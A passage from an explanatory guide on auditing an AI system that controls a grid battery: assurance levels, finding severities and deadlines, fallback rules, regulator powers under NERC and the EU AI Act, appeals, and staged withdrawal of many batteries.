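| Conditions of use | Safety device in service; demand within the proved range; at least 34 MWh in the battery by 5 pm when the forecast peak exceeds 100 MW |
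| Expiry | 30 April next year, or at once after retraining, a new meter or new equipment on the line |

If an auditor reports only that a system "passed", readers can't tell how much assurance that gives. Auditors in other industries distinguish limited assurance, where they report that they found nothing wrong, from reasonable assurance, where they state with more confidence that something is right. "We found no overload in 31,500 decisions" is a limited conclusion. "The network cannot overload the line at any demand from 70 to 115 MW, if the battery delivers what it orders" is much stronger, and it includes the assumption it depends on.

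Findings need a severity and a deadline that the regulator has fixed in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate them afterwards.

| Severity | Meaning | Example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | One more fault could overload the line | The safety device reads the same meter as the network | Fallback rule the same day; repair before the network returns |
| Major | The line is safe, but a safeguard is weak | Nobody receives an alert when the device blocks many orders | 30 days, and always before summer |
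| Minor | A record or procedure is incomplete | Two weeks of logs are missing | Next audit |

The utility and the vendor should see a draft and be able to correct factual errors, but not change the conclusions. If they disagree with the conclusions, the auditor can attach their objections. The regulator and the utility's board should receive the full report, and other owners of the same network should at least receive the findings about the network itself. The conditions and the expiry date should also be kept in the control room, so that operators can check them when demand is high.

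### What happens after a failed audit

Switching off a failed system is sometimes the most dangerous response. Suppose the auditor makes the critical finding in the table on a day when demand will stay near 112 MW for six hours. If the utility disconnects the battery, it must accept a 12 MW overload or cut off about 12 MW of demand. If it leaves the network running, the network will send 72 settings in that time. If one setting in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, the chance of at least one such error among the 72 is about 0.7%. Even if errors were ten times as common in the heat, the chance would be about 7%.

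The fixed fallback rule is better than either, as long as the meter works and the battery has charge. The auditor should therefore test the fallback first, so that the utility has a safe alternative if the network fails.

Restricting the AI's autonomy is another option, provided the restriction works in practice. Checking a setting takes two minutes, so operators cannot realistically check every order all day. Requiring approval only during the six hot hours would take 2.4 hours of work, and a utility could cover that with one extra person on shift. If the utility cannot find that person, the regulator should not accept operator approval as a safeguard.

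A repair deadline works best if missing it has an automatic effect. If the utility has not installed a separate meter by the date in the report, its permission to run the AI system should lapse without a new decision, so that the utility can't gain time by arguing. Fines should be highest for hiding a fault or ignoring a deadline, and low or zero for a fault that the utility reported and repaired. The utility may be unable to repair the AI system, so its contract should oblige the vendor to repair it and pay for the delay.

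Regulators already have some of these powers. NERC's regional entities can order a company to act at once when a violation threatens the grid, before any decision on penalties. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities can require a provider to correct a high-risk system or withdraw it from the market. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

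A utility that disagrees with a finding needs to be able to appeal quickly to someone who did not carry out the audit. Under NERC's rules, a company can contest a violation before the regional entity and then before NERC, FERC and the courts, which is thorough but can take years. For the battery, a panel with an engineer and an AI specialist could decide the technical question within a month. Restrictions imposed after a critical finding should stay in force during the appeal, because the fallback is only somewhat less efficient for the utility, while a wrong decision could leave the district without power. The vendor should also be able to appeal, since a finding about its network affects every customer.

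Withdrawal is hardest when fifty owners run the same network. An order to disconnect all fifty batteries on a hot evening could remove 1,000 MW at once, causing the failure the audit was meant to prevent. Before issuing one, the regulator should ask the grid operator how much capacity it can spare and when. The owners could then switch to the fallback rule in groups of five, or 100 MW at a time, starting on a cool night when the lines do not need the batteries. If the fault is too dangerous to wait, the grid operator has to arrange replacement power first, and may have to cut off some customers to avoid a larger blackout.
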